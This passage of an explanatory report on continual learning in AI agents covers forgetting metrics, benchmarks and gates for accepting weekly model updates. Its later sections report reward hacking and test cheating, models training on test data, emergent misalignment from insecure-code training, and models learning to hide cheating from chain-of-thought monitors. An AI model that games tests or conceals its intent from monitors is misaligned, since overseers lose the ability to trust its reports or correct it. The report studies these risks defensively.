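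Patel (2025) was more cautious and in June 2025 gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected a "broken early version" first. It is too early to judge the date, but Cursor's narrow training loop and the CLaaS prototype both look like early versions. Replying to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI-run fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning could probably handle the podcast-editing tasks Patel had complained about. He thought nobody had yet made this into an easy product, though Trajectory is now trying to sell something similar.

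One *AI 2027* author put the even-odds date at the end of 2028 and expected AI systems to speed up the research. That 2025 scenario about the near future of AI has developers fine-tuning on new data every week, and eventually every day, with crude versions appearing in early 2027. Cursor was already updating Composer several times a day in March 2026, so this part of the scenario arrived early for one shared coding model.

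## Measuring and checking a model that keeps changing

If the company's agent trains every week, the company will run about 50 slightly different models in a year. It needs to know that each one learned something without losing anything important, including the behaviors that make it safe to use.

### Scoring a sequence of updates

Most measures of continual learning come from a table of results described in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). A model trains on T tasks in order, and after each stage the researchers test it on every task, including those it hasn't trained on yet. R_i,j is the score on task j after training on task i. Suppose the coding agent trains on configuration files, then database queries, then billing fixes, with these invented success rates:

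| Tested after | Configuration | Database | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Configuration training | 60% | 44% | 36% |
| Database training | 70% | 75% | 40% |
| Billing training | 55% | 79% | 65% |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (55 + 79 + 65)/3, or 66.3%.

Backward transfer measures how later training changed the earlier tasks:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i), summed over the tasks before the last.

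Here it is ((55 − 60) + (79 − 75))/2 = −0.5 points. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting.

Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helped with a task before the model trained on it:

FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R_i−1,i − b_i), summed over the tasks after the first,

where b_i is the score on task i before any of this training. In the example it is ((44 − 50) + (40 − 30))/2 = +2 points.

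A backward transfer of −0.5 suggests that the agent forgot almost nothing, but its score on configuration files fell from 70% after the database stage to 55%. Backward transfer leaves out most of this drop because it compares the final score with the 60% measured right after configuration training, and the gain on databases offsets most of the rest. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, gives a forgetting rate that compares the final score with the best earlier score on each task. In the example, this is ((70 − 55) + (75 − 79))/2 = 5.5 points. Even that average doesn't show the 15-point loss on configuration files, so it is better to publish the whole table.

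People use a deployed agent while it is learning, so temporary losses matter too. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) adds up forgetting throughout training, which counts a loss even if the model later recovers. The same measures work for agents that learn only through notes. *LifeMem* uses backward transfer to test whether later memories make an agent worse at earlier tasks.

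The table covers only the tested tasks, so its numbers would not change if the agent became worse at explaining code to new staff or more willing to delete a database when asked.

### Benchmarks with a stream of related tasks

The jobs an agent gets at work vary in difficulty, so a rising score may only mean that the later jobs were easier. The gain score that Asawa and colleagues use in Continual Learning Bench avoids this problem by comparing each system's performance with and without experience. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. The best system's gain was about that size.

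The benchmark has six kinds of task, from sales forecasting to poker, each with a hidden structure that a model can't know from pretraining. In the database task, for example, prices are in whole cents for electronics and dollars for other goods. Results varied a lot between tasks. The coding agent Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting, but no system worked out the structure behind a set of medical studies.

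Asawa and colleagues also measured separately what an agent carries over when conditions change and what it learns afterwards. GPT-5.4 with a plain transcript carried over almost nothing, so its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. At the company, an agent like this might learn a codebase quickly but have to relearn it after every major reorganisation.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 jobs, each with five levels. An agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one job, the agent starts by identifying which bug fixes affect a company's chips and ends by writing a notice to customers about two chips already sold, using tests from earlier levels. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, passed the first level in 85.8% of the jobs but all five levels in only 23.3%. The drop doesn't show how much the agent learned, because later levels had more requirements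 and a failure ended the job.

Those figures come from a version in which the agent could revise a failed submission once after receiving feedback. Across 17 combinations of model and control program, the revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. So agents can use a correction immediately, but they might not remember it in the next job. To measure whether they do, researchers would need a matched run that resets the agent's memory before each job, according to the paper.

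Task order can also determine whether there is anything to learn. *PATH-Bench* (2026) takes 120 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks and measures how much seeing one task as a worked example helps a frozen model with another. It then uses these measurements to arrange tasks into sequences that test transfer and forgetting.

### Learning, prompting and model size

Continual Learning Bench separates learning from a model's starting ability but not from better prompting, because the weights stayed frozen in every system tested and all the experience reached the model as text. *Continual Learning Exam* also used frozen weights. Neither benchmark can therefore show whether training the company's agent would work better than giving it good notes. To test this, researchers would have to run the same tasks with an updated model and with the original model reading the best notes available.

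Neither benchmark compares models of known sizes either, though both compare cheaper and more expensive models from the same vendor. On Continual Learning Bench, the cheaper models gained more when each had the full transcript in context:

| Vendor | Cheaper model | Gain | More expensive model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% |

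The margins of error overlap for the Claude models but not for the Gemini models. This is weak evidence that a stronger model isn't automatically better at learning from experience.

On *Continual Learning Exam*, where scores also reflect starting ability, Opus 5 led Sonnet 5 by 15 points without feedback and by 7.5 points with feedback and a second try. The control program also affected scores. With feedback, the same six models averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. A company that wants a better agent without a larger model might do well to try a different control program first.

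### Testing each update before accepting it

An automatic loop will sometimes produce a worse model. In the 100-hour ImproveAnyTask run, the eighth model was worse than the seventh. The loop so needs a gate that tests each new version and discards it if it fails. At the company, the gate would run the old and new models on the same tickets, on tests of older skills such as database queries, and on requests the agent should refuse.

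A small test makes it easy to accept a lucky update. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 test tickets. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points.

If the loop tries 20 updates that leave the model's true accuracy at 60%, the best will score about 69% on average. With 100 such updates, the best will score about 72%. The gate would accept that version as a large improvement, but its accuracy on new tickets would still be 60%. Repeated selection therefore overfits the test, even if the model never trains on the questions.

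The lucky score can also lead the company to reject a real improvement. An update that truly raises the success rate to 65% will usually fail to beat a recorded 69%. The company should therefore retest the current model alongside each new one, and confirm any gain on tickets that weren't used to choose the update. It can use the new tickets that arrive every week. The agent running the training shouldn't be able to read these tickets, since some agents on PostTrainBench trained on the test data.

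Small losses can also pass a gate and add up. Cursor releases a new version of Composer if its score hasn't dropped significantly on any benchmark. On a 1,000-question test where the model scores 80%, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from chance, so a weekly loss of half a point would usually pass. After a year of such losses, the model would be 26 points worse. Comparing each version with the original release as well as with last week's would reveal the total loss.

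The grader makes mistakes too. In *Continual Learning Exam*, an AI grader agreed with human judgments on 96.9% of individual requirements, but a level has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent has to meet them all. If the grader had a 3.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, a perfect submission would pass only about 42% of the time. The actual rate of wrong rejections is probably lower, because the grader also wrongly accepts some work and its errors tend to cluster on difficult items. A gate that requires an update to pass every item on a long checklist could still reject many good updates.

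Selecting on safety tests has another drawback. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that selecting against cheating that developers can detect may favour cheating they can't. Training on staged temptations may also teach a model to recognise tests. The company could reduce both risks by keeping some safety tests out of the loop and using them only for occasional audits.

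### Losing safety behaviour through ordinary training

Later updates can erode a model's safety training as well as its skills. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that refusals depend on the same weights as skills, so an update that makes a model lose a skill can also make it stop refusing. Hou and colleagues cite the TRACE benchmark, in which training on new tasks in sequence eroded both instruction following and safety. Fine-tuning on data as harmless as school mathematics has also lowered safety scores.

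Training can also teach bad behaviour that spreads beyond the task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and others trained a model to write insecure code. The model then misbehaved in unrelated conversations, suggesting that a bored user take expired medicine and offering ideas for making money that involved theft and violence. In a follow-up, a model that learned 19th-century names for birds began to express 19th-century views about women.

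An August 2026 study at Anthropic found a more limited effect. Richard Qi and others deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus, called "Hacker Opus", on practice tasks that rewarded cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model when nothing suggested grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with requests it normally refused if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and the grader was visible.

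The two results may differ because the models learned different things. Insecure code might suggest a malicious author, while a broken test suggests only that passing matters more than doing the work. This is speculative, but it affects what the company should test. Its agent is graded on every practice ticket, so it might learn to cheat on tickets and still behave well in conversation, which a safety test made up only of conversations would miss.

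### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during training, Claude Mythos Preview began writing comments to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model also filled its answers with warnings and qualifications, because a reward meant to encourage honesty scored these higher. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

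By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. This is a concern for any plan to have models write a billion practice tasks, because Anthropic couldn't keep up with far fewer, even with automatic tools and expert staff. The company carrying out such a plan would lack the staff and probably the tools.

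Telling a model not to cheat may not prevent it from cheating. In an experiment by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, open models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment during reinforcement learning, despite instructions not to.

Newer models cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security start-up Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and above 10% for models from several other developers.

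Even a low rate of cheating matters in an automatic training loop. If one in ten of the agent's 2,000 tickets offered a chance to cheat, a rate of 4.1% would mean about eight cheated tickets in six months. Training would reinforce the cheating in each one that passed its tests, making similar cheating more likely. The rate could then rise with every update, so the company would need to check successful attempts for cheating before training on them.

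Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If the method works on a company's own model updates, engineers could remove the pressure that causes an unwanted trait instead of adding a penalty for the trait.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models generate written reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. Google analysed an existing small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on this reasoning.

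The figures come from Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. If the model cheated 100 times at the start, and cheating rose by the same 26% as the associated features, the number of unmentioned cases would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout, which supports the view that training on the reasoning made the model mention cheating less often.

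OpenAI reported the same danger in 2025. Its researchers found that training directly against suspicious reasoning can lead a model to hide its intent while it continues to cheat, according to thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. For this reason, Google avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

An automatic loop could easily make this mistake, because an agent told to reduce cheating has an obvious measure to train on. Using the measure only in the gate would be safer, but choosing among hundreds of versions by how innocent their reasoning looks would still create a weaker form of the same pressure. The company should check the solutions themselves, for instance by looking for edited tests, and keep at least one monitor out of training and selection.

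### Why testing before release shows less

Developers normally do their safety work after training, when they run thousands of test scenarios and release the version that passed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a LessWrong sequence on continual learning, argues that developers lose this advantage when a model learns after release, because people are no longer using the version that was tested.

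The essay considers several ways to adapt testing. A developer could give the model invented memories before testing it, but months of real work produce chains of events that are hard to imitate. The developer could also test the model regularly while people use it, which would be expensive. Or the developer could test the model without memories and hope that the results still apply once it has them. According to the essay, this might be enough if updates are small and written in plain text. The pace of learning also limits testing. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time for automatic benchmarks, but not for a week-long investigation by safety researchers.

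The essay also explains why a model's values might change while it works. A developer can remove practice tasks that reward bad behaviour, but nobody selects a company's tickets with safety in mind. The essay compares this to people becoming less honest about their time when they bill by the hour. An agent might also reflect on conflicts between its goals, reorder its priorities and save the result. If many agents share memories or weight updates, one agent's change could spread to the rest.

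A model that keeps learning could also pick up dangerous knowledge that its developers left out of pretraining. Someone could feed it the material in small pieces, which would be harder to filter out than a complete training set.

How serious these risks are depends on how far updates can take the model from the tested version and whether people can read those updates. The company can delete a note or remove an adapter, but years of changes merged into the main weights would be much harder to check or undo. The essay therefore expects developers to keep the models that learn most freely mostly in-house, and to release fixed snapshots only as often as they can test them thoroughly. It presents this as uncertain, partly because competition or open-source releases could push developers to go faster.

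The essay also describes benefits for safety. Readable memories would let people monitor what an agent has learned as well as what it is currently thinking. An agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, provided it is honest. Developers could also correct bad behaviour soon after it appears by training the agent further instead of adding another line to its instructions. But the essay warns that a method that teaches skills well may not correct values equally well.

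Readable memory is also easy for an agent to copy. If a few text files hold everything it has learned, it can use them to start another agent with the same habits, without stealing any weights. The essay still considers hidden shared memories the greater danger, and generally favours learning through text. This gives the company a reason to keep a lesson in the notes unless training it into the weights makes the agent clearly better at its work.
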